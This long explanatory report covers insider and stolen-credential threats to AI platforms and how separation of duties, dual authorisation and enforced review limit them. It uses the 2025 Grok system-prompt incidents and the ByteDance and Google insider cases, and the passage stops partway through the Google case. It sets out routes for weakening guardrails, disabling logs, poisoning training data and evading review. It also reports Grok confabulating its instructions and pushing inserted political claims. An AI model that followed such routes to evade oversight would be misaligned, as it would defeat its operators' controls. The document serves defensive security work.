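# Insider misuse and stolen administrator credentials on AI platforms, and how separation of duties limits them

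## How an AI platform is administered, and what separation of duties means

An AI operations platform is the set of systems an organisation uses to train, store, configure, serve and monitor AI models. Most users only type questions into it. A much smaller group, the administrators, change settings, permissions and deployments in a part of the platform called the control plane. Each administrator does this with an administrator token, a digital credential that lets anyone who holds it make control-plane changes. Programs also hold these tokens, because much of the routine work is automated.

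Every organisation needs someone with this power to correct a bad instruction or replace a faulty model. But the same power lets an administrator cancel the organisation's own safety rules, and anyone who steals the token gains all of it. The usual remedy, which predates computers, is to divide a sensitive task so that no one person can carry out all its steps. Auditors and security engineers call this separation of duties.

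### The parts of a platform

A hypothetical insurance company runs a chatbot for its policyholders. It built the chatbot by further training a freely available model on its old support conversations. Its safety policy forbids the chatbot from giving medical advice or disclosing one customer's claims to another.

Work on the bot begins with the training data, in this case the old conversations, and the code that fits the model to them. An administrator who can write to the training data can add invented conversations in which a helpful agent recommends dosages. This is the slowest way to break the policy, because nothing changes for customers until the next training run.

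Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. The insurer keeps them in a registry, a store of model versions. Anyone who can read the registry can copy the weights and run the model without the insurer's safeguards. Anyone who can write to it can file a different model under the approved version's name. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes both dangers in its fourteen categories of threat to applications built on language models. It classes a compromised registry or update channel as "live model poisoning" and insider access to model files as theft. If the insurer had rented a model from a cloud supplier, the supplier would hold the weights, and the insurer would have to guard an API key, a secret string that lets a program use a service in the name of an account.

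A serving system loads one version of the weights, takes in customers' messages and returns answers. A single setting determines which version it loads, so changing that setting swaps the model. The serving system also inserts the system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary English, before each customer's message. One sentence in the prompt forbids medical advice, and deleting it takes seconds and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

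A guardrail is a filter outside the model that blocks or alters inputs or outputs. The insurer's guardrail scans each answer for claim numbers that do not belong to the customer asking. An administrator can delete the guardrail or, less noticeably, raise the score at which it blocks an answer.

Finally, a platform needs a log of conversations and a log of the changes that administrators make. Amazon Bedrock, a service through which companies run models in Amazon's cloud, keeps the two separate. Without the log of changes, according to Prowler's *CloudTrail logs Amazon Bedrock API calls for security auditing*, edits to prompts, guardrails and knowledge bases can become invisible. *AWS Bedrock Model Invocation Logging Disabled or Modified*, a detection rule from the security-software company Elastic, covers two attacks on the log of conversations. An intruder can delete the logging configuration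 or redirect the logs to a store that the intruder controls. Either way, a single control-plane action cuts off the data for every detector that reads conversations.

Customers can also attack the bot by trying to trick it into giving advice, but they have to get past the prompt and the guardrail in each conversation, and the log records each attempt. An administrator who edits the prompt or the guardrail can remove that obstacle for every customer at once.

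### One token, two kinds of holder

Suppose someone deletes the insurer's guardrail with the token of an administrator called Ruth. The platform checks that the token is genuine, has not expired and carries permission to delete guardrails. These checks give the same result whether Ruth or a thief sent the command. Tokens are designed to work this way. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), defined a "capability" as an unforgeable ticket that a system can accept as proof of its presenter's authority. Such a ticket establishes what the presenter may do without identifying them.

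The records have the same limit, because they identify a credential and investigators must infer who used it. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* explains that a Bedrock log entry shows whether a request came with the account's root credentials, a user's credentials, temporary credentials for a role, or from another AWS service. Elastic advises investigators to also check the network address and software behind the request. This may expose a careless thief, but it will not help much if the thief is working through Ruth's own laptop.

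An insider (an employee, contractor or supplier's worker with legitimate access) and a credential thief pose the same problem when they act. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards agency NIST, treats them together. Its reason for logging privileged actions is that authorised users, or outsiders who have taken over their accounts, may misuse their privileges.

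The insider and the thief differ a good deal before and after the act. Ruth already knows which filter matters and which colleague approves requests without reading them. A thief usually has to look around first, which leaves traces. The rule reproduced in detection.fyi's *AWS Bedrock Guardrail Deleted or Weakened* includes an instruction for investigators to search for earlier commands that list or display guardrails. An insider may act because of a grievance, a buyer or a belief that the policy is wrong, whereas a thief with no tie to the company is more likely to want money, computing time or secrets.

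Revoking the token may end the thief's access, provided the thief has not used it to create another. If Ruth is the one misusing it, she will get a new one in the morning, so the company has to act against her as well. NIST has a separate control for disabling the accounts of individuals who pose a significant risk. The prospect of discovery deters insiders far more than thieves, because the log entries are under Ruth's name whether she or the thief acted, and she could lose her salary and be held legally liable.

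Some safeguards work against a thief using stolen administrator credentials but not against a malicious insider. Under one NIST control, the system shows each user the time of their last logon. An honest administrator would notice a 2 a.m. session that was not hers, but the notice does nothing to stop an administrator who is misusing her own account. Alerts for unusual hours or locations are also less effective against insiders, who can misuse their access during normal hours from their usual desks. Requiring a second person to approve an action limits both threats, because the insider then needs an accomplice or a careless colleague, and the thief needs a second token or a convincing story. The thief still starts with an advantage, since the request arrives under a name the colleague trusts.

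### Where the remedy comes from

Saltzer and Schroeder proposed eight design principles for protecting stored information, two of which underlie almost all later work. *Separation of privilege* holds that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. They credited Roger Needham with making this point about computers in 1973, and gave the examples of bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only when two people give the correct command. Once different people hold the keys, they wrote, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise the information. The principle therefore covers both thieves who obtain credentials by deception and insiders who abuse the trust placed in them.

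*Least privilege* means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake. It also shortens an investigation, because fewer people and programs could have been responsible. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that violates one deserves a careful second look.

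Twelve years later, David Clark and David Wilson's *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987) argued that military computer security was mostly about keeping secrets, while companies worried more about fraud and error in their records. Accountants already guarded against these by splitting transactions among employees. In a purchase, one employee authorises the order, another records the arrival of the goods, another records the invoice and yet another authorises payment. A buyer who invents an order for a friend's firm then can't get it paid, because the employee who records arrivals never receives the goods. Clark and Wilson applied this to software with a rule that the person who certifies a procedure for changing data may not also run it. They accepted that employees who collude can defeat the scheme, and suggested choosing the participants at random so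 that collusion would succeed only by chance.

Computer scientists later developed a refinement that suits small teams, in which the restriction applies to the item instead of the person. A clerk may both prepare vouchers and issue cheques, but never issue a cheque for a voucher he or she prepared. Likewise, an engineer at the insurer could write prompts and review other people's prompts on the same day.

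Neither text dealt with administrators who run the machines themselves, and the best-known attempt to apply separation of duties to such administrators came after a failure. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor who had been a system administrator, disclosed top-secret American surveillance programmes to journalists. The Washington Times (2013) reported that General Keith Alexander, the agency's director, told a House committee that the agency had about 1,000 system administrators. Rappler reported Alexander as saying that Snowden had raised no red flag while taking the files.

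Alexander's answer was a "two-man rule", though press accounts of it differ slightly. Techdirt's *NSA's Response To Snowden Leaks Isn't To Stop Spying* (2013) quotes a newspaper account of a second check on each attempt to reach sensitive information. According to Schneier on Security's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins*, an administrator may access or move key information only with another administrator present, and locked server rooms admit only teams of two. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Chief* (2013) describes two administrators working simultaneously. A colleague can control entry by approving requests from another building, but one in the room can also see what the administrator does next.

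Every version of the rule governed reading and moving secrets, which is what Snowden had done. The equivalent on an AI platform is copying weights. The rule alone would not cover an edit to a system prompt.

Besides adopting the rule, the NSA would restrict access to data instead of storing so much of it together, deputy defence secretary Ashton Carter said, according to Fox News. Alexander also set out to cut the number of system administrators by 90 percent. Schneier on Security's *Protecting Against Leakers* presents that kind of cut as the best defence, partly because two-person control can double personnel costs. The episode is weak evidence that a two-person rule works, because Alexander was announcing a programme that had no results yet. In July 2013 he spoke of some 15,000 sites still to fix. Techdirt objected that the agency was making life harder for the next whistleblower when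 it should have been collecting less data. Whether or not one shares that view of the NSA, a second approver stops departures from what the organisation wants, including those that outsiders might welcome.

### Three remedies, applied to the chatbot

The older texts tend to conflate safeguards that work differently. *Separation of duties* divides a sensitive task so that no one person can carry out all its steps. *Multi-party approval* is a technical rule that lets an action run only after a set number of different people have approved it. *Compartmentalisation* keeps assets in separate stores under separate permissions, so that access to one does not give access to the others. *Least privilege* supports all of these by giving each person or program only the access its task needs, for only as long as the task needs it.

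On the insurer's platform they have the following effects.

| Act | Separation of duties | Multi-party approval | Compartmentalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add harmful training data | Those who collect conversations cannot admit them to the training set | A new data set needs a second signature | A token for prompts does not open the data store |
| Edit the system prompt | The author of a prompt cannot release it | New text goes live only after a colleague approves it | Little effect on someone whose job is editing this prompt |
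| Weaken the guardrail | Prompt writers have no rights over the filter | Any looser setting needs a second person | A stolen prompt-editing token does not reach the filter |
| Swap the model | Those who train a model do not choose which version serves customers | The serving system loads a new version only after approval | Write access to the registry does not extend to the serving settings |
| Stop the logging | Security staff control the logs | Deletion needs two people | The logs sit in an account that platform tokens cannot open |
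| Copy the weights | Little effect, since copying is a single step | Export needs a second person | Access to prompts or logs does not open the registry |

Separation of duties alone does little to stop someone from copying a model's weights, because copying can take a single command, so there is hardly any process to divide. A company can still require multi-party approval before that command runs, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses such approval for access to its weights. But requiring approval each time a researcher used a model would bring work to a halt. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes limiting the number of people who can access the weights unilaterally. Everyone else would do ordinary development, including training and testing, through interfaces that the company can then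 harden, without holding the weights file.

Any of these arrangements can exist as written policy without the system enforcing it. Saltzer and Schroeder asked that the system check every access to every object. If the insurer requires two signatures for an export but leaves a backup of the weights in a folder that Ruth can open, she can copy them without the signatures. Permission to change permissions causes a subtler failure. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that to learn whether a user named O'Hara can read a file, one must also ask whether O'Hara can change the list of people who may read it, whether O'Hara can change who controls that list, and so on upwards. If an administrator cannot delete a guardrail alone but can switch off the approval rule for deleting guardrails alone, the rule delays the deletion by only about a minute.

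The approver can also be the weak point. A colleague who approves forty requests a day without opening them adds little beyond a delay and a second name in the log. How much a second person helps depends on how often both people fail on the same request, which can't be judged from the number of signatures.

### The matching controls in NIST SP 800-53

NIST's catalogue of controls, SP 800-53, includes official versions of these ideas. NIST published the current fifth revision in 2020, and the minor release of August 2025 does not list the controls below as revised.

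Under AC-5, NIST's control for separation of duties, an organisation must identify and document the duties that need different people, then set access permissions to match. The permissions matter more, because a written division of duties does not stop someone from misusing a token that has every permission. NIST says the control lowers the risk of malicious activity "without collusion". It therefore leaves the risk that people will collude, a limit that Clark and Wilson also accepted.

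AC-6 applies least privilege to people and to the processes that act on their behalf. One of its enhancements (optional additions to a control) calls for separate processing domains, so that an organisation can grant a user wide powers in one area and few elsewhere. This enhancement comes closest to compartmentalisation as defined above.

AC-3(2), dual authorisation, corresponds to multi-party approval. Two authorised people must approve a command before it runs, and NIST suggests rotating the duty to make collusion harder. The text does not specify whether the requester counts as one of the two. It also lets the organisation decide which commands need two people. The insurer could list "delete guardrail", forget "change the model that serves customers", and still satisfy the wording, even though one administrator could change that model alone.

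A related enhancement, CM-5(4), applies dual authorisation to system changes. *CM-5 Access Restrictions for Change* states that both people need the skill to judge whether a proposed change correctly implements what the organisation approved. This is difficult on an AI platform, where a reviewer may have to predict how changing one sentence in a prompt will affect thousands of conversations.

NIST also provides for emergencies. Under AC-3(10), an organisation may allow named roles to override access controls in conditions it has defined in advance, such as a threat to life, and must audit the override. Administrators call this emergency access or break-glass access. The insurer will want some version of it, because if the bot starts recommending dosages at midnight, one person should be able to stop it without waiting for a second approver. But emergency access also lets one person bypass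 every rule just described. A sensible compromise would let one person switch the bot off but require two to loosen its restrictions.

NIST wrote all this for computer systems in general and is still adapting it to AI. In a draft outline for predictive systems, which score or forecast, NIST (2026) extends least privilege to services and AI agents as well as humans. It advises organisations to consider separate identities for training pipelines, for the services that run models and for the agents that monitor them. A token stolen from the insurer's training pipeline would then not give access to the logs. The draft's list of controls omits AC-5 and dual authorisation, but NIST calls the list incomplete and assumes that organisations already apply its standard set of moderate-level controls. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* describes the wider project, which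 received that name in October 2026. The project explicitly covers model weights and configuration settings, and NIST plans separate guidance for language-model assistants and for AI developers.

### Preventing an act and finding it afterwards

Multi-party approval blocks an action until a second person agrees to it. A log only helps the company detect the action afterward, but it is cheaper and less of a nuisance, and sometimes it is enough. If someone deletes the sentence about medical advice from the prompt and an alert goes off ten minutes later, the company can restore the old prompt and review ten minutes of conversations. Detection is not enough when someone copies the model's weights, because the company cannot get them back.

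Saltzer and Schroeder made the same distinction. They accepted that recording a breach might be an alternative to preventing it when the owner can make the stolen information worthless, as a general can by changing a battle plan once he knows the enemy has read it. An insurer can do this with a stolen API key by replacing it, but it can't make stolen model weights worthless.

Detection also needs someone to judge the alert. Elastic runs its rule for disabled conversation logging every five minutes and rates a hit as high severity, but legitimate administrators also trigger it when they move logs to a new store or adjust them for compliance. The reviewer has to find out whether there was a good reason for the change, and cannot be the person who made it.

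The same reasoning applies to who keeps the logs. A forced filing cabinet stays visibly broken, but Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a clever attacker on a computer can undo the damage and erase the evidence of tampering. An administrator who controls both the guardrail and the log can weaken the guardrail, let harmful answers through, then restore it and delete the log entries. Under AC-5, NIST therefore asks that staff who administer access not also administer audit functions. Under another group of controls, AU-9, an organisation can store audit records on a physically separate system, write them to write-once media, give privileged users read-only access and require two people for any deletion.

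At the insurer, the security team would own the log store, in an account that the chatbot's administrators could read but not alter. The security team would have no rights over the prompt, the filter or the weights, because a security administrator with those rights could change the chatbot and then alter the record of the change.

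## Unapproved changes to Grok's system prompt at xAI, 2025

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. People use it on its own website and on X, the social network that xAI had acquired by May 2025, where it replies publicly to users who address it. Twice in the first half of 2025, xAI said that someone had changed Grok's system prompt without approval. Each change involved a few lines of text, and the public noticed the effects before xAI explained them.

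### The February instruction

Days after xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, a user on X asked it who spread the most disinformation on the platform and told it to print every instruction it was following. eWeek reported that the output included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The same line also appeared in Grok's displayed reasoning. The instruction did not fully work. According to Reason (2025), Grok still called Musk a "notable contender" for the top spreader of disinformation.

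A chatbot can invent instructions it never received, so the printout alone proved little. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI and its head of engineering, then confirmed the change. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that an employee had pushed a change they thought would help "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". Babuschkin said that Musk was not involved and that xAI reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. He also said that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. Reason quoted another remark, in which he wished the employee had talked to him first.

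By Babuschkin's account, one employee's access was enough to change what Grok told the public about xAI's owner. Culture may explain why an engineer doesn't ask first, but it doesn't explain why an unapproved change could reach users.

eWeek also paraphrases Babuschkin as saying that code reviewers missed the change, which is hard to reconcile with the employee having asked nobody. Reviewers may have looked at the edit and let it through, or no reviewer may have seen it. Blocking unreviewed changes would only address the second case, because a reviewer can still overlook a bad line.

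Babuschkin wrote that the system was working as it should because xAI left its prompts open and users had caught the problem. Users did catch it quickly, but this instruction was easy to notice because it named the company's owner, and people were already asking Grok about him. An instruction that biased answers on a subject that drew less attention could have stayed in place much longer.

### The change of 14 May

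At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X. The bot then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Journalists, courts and human-rights groups have widely disputed this claim about attacks on white farmers. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes a user who wanted to confirm a baseball player's salary and got a passage on farm murders. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) mentions a similar reply to a question about a picture of a dog. When users complained that the answers were off-topic, Grok apologised and then brought up South Africa again. CNBC and Gizmodo each confirmed the pattern.

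The replies stopped within a few hours, and someone deleted many of them. According to Platformer, xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before posting a statement late on Thursday 15 May.

In its statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and broke company policy. It said that its existing code review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident" and that it had investigated thoroughly. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI had reversed the change.

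xAI did not disclose who made the change, what the added text was, or how it got past review. It did not even say outright that an employee was responsible. It promised to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, which suggests one, and the press wrote of a rogue employee. But a thief using an employee's token could have made the same edit, and xAI published nothing that would rule this out.

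In May xAI confirmed only that an instruction on a political topic existed, whereas in February a named executive had confirmed the wording of the earlier instruction. Grok's own replies contained more detail, but they are not evidence of what happened inside xAI. One attributed the incident to "some rogue employee". Another, preserved in the AI Incident Database, included the claim that Grok had instructions to accept white genocide as real. Grok also produced what purported to be its temporary system prompt, with an order to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. A language model prompted to explain its behaviour will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it has access to the facts. Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, had also noted in February that Grok 3 apparently searched X for relevant posts every time it answered, so the rogue employee explanation could have come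 from other people's guesses or from xAI's statement.

It is also unclear how far the change affected Grok's answers on other subjects. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that xAI attributed this to the same unauthorised change. The Decoder wrote on 19 May that xAI had not clarified the matter, and suggested that an order to distrust mainstream accounts of South Africa had also affected Grok's answers about other history. If so, even an honest reviewer who read the new text might not have foreseen all its effects.

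### What became of xAI's promises

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, so that the public could review every change. It promised additional checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. And it promised a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock, for incidents that automated systems missed.

Outsiders can confidently judge only xAI's publication of its prompts. xAI posted them within days, which put it ahead of most competitors. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight developers that November and found that only xAI and Anthropic had published prompts for current systems. Anthropic published the prompts for its website and apps, while xAI also published the text it inserted before requests sent through its API.

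There is little evidence for the story, which soon followed the new repository's release, that xAI merged an outsider's proposed change to the prompts, meaning accepted it into the official files. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced by frontpage, a commenter joked that the review process was going "swimmingly well" and linked to the repository's third proposed change. The comment does not establish who proposed the change or whether xAI merged it. The same commenter had noted earlier in the thread that publishing prompts on GitHub means little unless the live prompts come from there. If the repository was only a copy, a careless merge would have shown that someone at xAI approved a change without reading it, but it would not have altered Grok's answers.

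By July there was good reason to think that the prompt xAI published was a separate copy of the one Grok ran on. xAI updated the published prompt over the 4 July weekend, and PolitiFact reports that Grok then praised Hitler in replies on X, after which xAI took it offline for a time. Willison read the published prompt and guessed that the cause was a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. A post-mortem on Grok's X account then gave different lines as the cause, among them "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison did not find that text in the history of the published prompts, so the public had been reviewing a different prompt from the one in use. He concluded that xAI's manual updates to the repository were inadequate, and that each new prompt should appear there automatically when it went live.

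The July episode was a different kind of failure from the one in May. The post-mortem attributed it to the wording of the instructions and did not allege that anyone had acted without permission. If xAI's new checks were running by then, they did not stop these lines from being added. A second approver can block an edit that the company never agreed to, but has much less effect when the company wants the edit and misjudges its consequences. Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that the prompt was the main problem, since a small change of prompt can't push other companies' models that far. On this view, xAI's looser training left Grok too dependent on the system prompt to restrain it.

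Even an accurate repository would not show all of xAI's influence on Grok. The Decoder cites tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of disinformation, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. The company could have altered the answers by further training or by adjusting the probabilities of particular outputs. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone called for openness about such methods too.

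xAI may since have stopped publishing Grok's prompts. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute still described xAI's releases as regular. But SourcePulse, a site that tracks code projects, has an undated listing for *grok-prompts* that marks the project inactive and gives its last change as six months earlier. In 2026 Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts of its chat systems. The listing and Willison's passing remark suggest that xAI has stopped, but they don't prove it.

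There is little information about the other promises. xAI never specified its additional checks. In its July post-mortem, xAI wrote that it observed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began investigating immediately, but it did not say whether the promised monitoring team or the public spotted them first.

### Review as a rule, and review that software enforces

xAI had a review process in May, and someone got around it. That is possible when review is a rule for people to follow. An engineer is supposed to show a prompt change to a colleague, and most do, but the platform accepts the change either way. Enforced review, a form of multi-party approval, makes the platform refuse any change that lacks proof of approval.

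Google has described a working version called Binary Authorization for Borg. Borg is the system that starts programs in Google's data centres and assigns them to machines. It launches more than four billion containers (packaged programs) a week, according to Google Cloud. Before Borg starts a program that handles sensitive data, Binary Authorization for Borg checks whether the program came from reviewed code. Google's *Protecting programmatic access to user data* (2019), which introduced the design to the public, treats an outsider who has compromised an employee's credentials as an insider risk.

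Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how it works. Nobody outside xAI knows how the May editor evaded review, so we go through the parts of such a system and ask which routes around review each would have closed. We assume that xAI kept Grok's prompt as a text file alongside its code, as the company's mention of "code review" suggests.

The first part is a protected branch. A branch is one line of successive versions of a set of files, and the main branch usually holds the version that goes to users. Anyone with write access can push an edit directly to an unprotected branch, and Babuschkin's account suggests the February change was made this way. A protected branch rejects direct edits and accepts a proposed change only after someone approves it. If the May editor pushed a new prompt to the main branch and ignored a written rule about review, protection would have stopped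 the change.

Protection does not work if authors can approve their own proposals. Google requires approval from at least one engineer other than the author, and the owners of a system must approve changes to it. The repository should also cancel an approval if the author later edits the proposal, because otherwise someone could get a harmless sentence approved and then replace it. Under these rules, an xAI employee working alone at 3:15 a.m. would have had to find a willing colleague or wait until morning. The rules would not stop a person who controls two accounts, or a change that a colleague approves without reading. eWeek's version of the February incident is close to the second case.

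Someone has to administer the repository's settings, and that person can often bypass the protection or switch it off. An editor with an administrator's token could have disabled protection at 3:14, pushed the prompt at 3:15 and restored protection a minute later. Saltzer and Schroeder raised this problem about permission to change permissions. The rule therefore has to apply to administrators too, and any change to the rule must also require a second person. Google treats each service's security policy as code, so loosening the policy requires the same review as any other change. This chain of controls has to end somewhere, and at Google it ends with the systems that enforce the policies. Google Cloud states only that strict automated requirements and additional manual controls protect those systems.

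So far all of this protects the repository, and Grok's users never touch the repository. They talk to a program on a server. An editor with access to the server could have loaded a different prompt there and left the reviewed file as it was. Google guards against this when it deploys a program:

1. A build system, isolated from the employees who start the builds, turns source code into a finished program.
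2. The build system signs a certificate that records which source files went in. The certificate also contains a cryptographic hash of the program, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the file.
3. When an employee or another program asks Borg to run the result, Borg's central controller has it checked against the service's policy. By default the code must come from the proper place in the repository, and the configuration must have gone through the same review as code.
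4. Only if the program passes does the controller issue the credentials with which it proves its identity to other services. Otherwise the program does not start, even when the person asking has every right to deploy it.

In May this check would have stopped an editor from starting Grok's reply bot with an altered prompt in its configuration. It would have failed if the bot fetched its prompt while running, such as from a database or a form on an internal web page, because it would have approved the program without examining the prompt. Any platform that keeps prompts in a writable database, as McKinsey's Lilli did, would have the same gap. To close it, xAI would have to sign each approved prompt separately and have the bot verify the signature whenever it loads one.

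The last part is an emergency route for outages, when Google may need to run code that nobody has reviewed. A developer can override the block with a special flag but has to give a justification. The system logs the justification with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies both Google's central security team and the team that owns the service. If xAI had offered such a route, the May editor could have used it, and Grok would still have started talking about South Africa. But the security team would have received a notice with the account's name and a copy of the text, and could have started work while it was still early morning in California. Google also re-checks running programs at least once a day and alerts their owners to any that break policy. A daily check would have been too slow for Grok, since the episode lasted only hours.

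Enforced review of new prompt text need not delay the repair. The previous version of the prompt is already approved and signed, so a single engineer on the night shift could restore it without a second person or the emergency route.

Google built the design mainly to protect user data, so it would need adjusting for prompts. Google requires the full check for services that can access user data or other sensitive information, while other services may have looser rules or no check. A bot that reads public posts and writes public replies might fall into the looser group, even though the harm in May came entirely from what Grok published. Google also makes exceptions where human review before deployment is a poor fit, such as iterative development of machine-learning code, and uses other controls instead. Prompt writing is similarly iterative, because writers repeatedly change the wording and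 check the answers. xAI could let them edit freely on a test copy and enforce review only for the public version.

Google Cloud gives no figures for how many unreviewed changes are blocked or how often developers use the emergency flag. The argument for the design therefore depends on its logic and on the fact that a very large company can run it every day. No part of the design helps if the reviewer agrees with the bad change, or approves it because the order came from the top of the company.

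Outside readers offer some protection in that case because they don't work for xAI, but they need to see the prompt Grok is actually using. A build system that signs every approved prompt could also publish it at the same time, which would give Willison the automatic updates he asked for. If xAI had used such a system in July, the line about offending the politically correct would have been in the public repository before Grok used it.

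## Employees accused of sabotage, theft and eavesdropping at ByteDance, Google and OpenAI

xAI never named the person who changed Grok's prompt in May 2025. Three other cases have left a fuller public record because they reached the courts. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, sued a former intern over disrupted training runs. American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with stealing documents about the company's AI systems, and an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recorder in a room where executives met. Requiring a second person's approval could have blocked much of the sabotage alleged at ByteDance, but no approval rule applies to a recorder behind a television.

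### Disrupted training runs at ByteDance

Tian Keyu became an intern in ByteDance's commercial technology team in 2021, and his work included image generation. According to *田柯宇发誓，说谎会“终生研究受挫* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, he was the group's longest-serving intern, and interns led many of its projects. The interns shared a cluster of machines fitted with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training a model.

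ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024. In a notice to all staff that November, summarised in 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026), the company accused him of writing and altering code in June and July to attack his team's training runs. It said he did this because he was unhappy with how the team divided its resources. Tian repeatedly denied wrongdoing during the investigation, and South China Morning Post's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages* reports that his denials led the company to sue. Xu's *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern* (2024) reports that the company asked for 8 million yuan in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

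Rumours on Chinese social media had put the damage far higher, at more than 8,000 GPUs and tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called them "seriously exaggerated", according to Reuters' *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says*. TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) reports that the company also denied any effect on its online services or other commercial projects. The claim of about $1.1 million is better evidence than the rumours because, although a company has reasons to play down a security failure in public, it has no reason to ask a court for less than it thinks it can prove.

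The court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan, a sixteenth of the damages it sought, and ordered Tian to forfeit all his wages. 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026) reports these terms from a ruling that Bloomberg reviewed. The award was for breach of contract, so it may reflect the terms of his internship more than the cost of the lost training. ByteDance has appealed, and the appeal was still under way in mid-October 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

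Tian gave his own account in a podcast that month, and 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) compares it with the others. He said that a new intern had been taking colleagues' computing resources and shutting down their programs, and that complaints to the team's leader had changed nothing. Tian had GPT write a program that stopped or stalled the new intern's jobs. By his count, he did this about five times in roughly ten days. He called it wrong and immature, but denied wanting the GPUs for himself.

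Less than 13 hours after the podcast, a statement of more than 10,000 characters appeared online, and five of Tian's former colleagues vouched for it by name. According to 虎嗅网's summary, the sabotage lasted from March to July 2024. The statement accuses Tian of altering the cluster's copy of PyTorch, a free software library that most AI researchers use to build and train models. It also accuses him of adding noise to the weights of T5, a language model that image and video generators use to interpret written requests, and of replacing random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's chance choices and let researchers repeat a run. The changes looked like occasional faults. Runs for several projects, including a video generator called Goku, kept stopping partway through, and staff took turns for months looking for the cause.

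ByteDance's notice covers two months, so it doesn't fully support either version. The former colleagues have an obvious grievance, but they were also well placed to see what happened. 凤凰网科技 checked three of the people who vouched for the statement and found that Goku lists two of them as joint first authors. Those two probably worked on an affected project, but this doesn't verify what they say about the code.

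The remedy depends on whose account is right. If Tian only stalled another intern's jobs, least privilege would have been enough. His token should have let him control only his own jobs. The same limit should have applied to the intern he was retaliating against, who, according to Tian, used administrator rights to shut down other people's work. Software that assigns GPUs can enforce each person's share automatically, so no intern needs the power to end a colleague's run.

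The colleagues describe tampering with a shared copy of PyTorch, which is harder to guard against. Researchers write fairly short programs that use PyTorch for most of the work, and the machines load it from the shared copy. Anyone who can write to that copy can change how every researcher's program behaves. The researchers' own files don't change, so a reviewer who reads them finds nothing wrong.

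ByteDance could have put the shared library under the kind of enforced review that would have protected Grok's prompt. A shared library changes rarely, so having a second engineer approve each change would take little work, and Google's exemption for experimental machine-learning code would make no sense there. The cluster could then load an approved copy that interns cannot write to and compare its hash with the approved one before each run. If the colleagues are right about PyTorch, that comparison could have exposed the altered file in seconds. The same check works for the T5 weights, which are also a file.

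However, a hash check examines files only before a program starts, and Tian says he interfered with programs that were already running. ByteDance would also have needed to stop users from accessing each other's running programs.

The most worrying item in the statement is the noise in the T5 weights. Researchers can see when a run stops, but if it finishes normally with slightly damaged weights, they get a worse model and may blame their own method. Training also fails for innocent reasons, such as a broken chip or a bad setting, so a team can spend a long time investigating these before it suspects a colleague.

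ByteDance could not rely on deterrence either. About ten days after the court accepted the case, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave a best-paper award to a paper on which Tian was first author. The dispute also seems to have done him little harm with investors, who by October 2026 had put nearly $30 million into his new company at a valuation of $200 million. In *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒* (2026), 杨 quotes him as saying that the attention had certainly helped the business.

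### Copied documents at Google

Between May 2022 and April 2023, Google software engineer Linwei Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material on the company's AI technology to his personal Google Cloud account, according to trial evidence reported in China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). While at Google, he also negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. Prosecutors said he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

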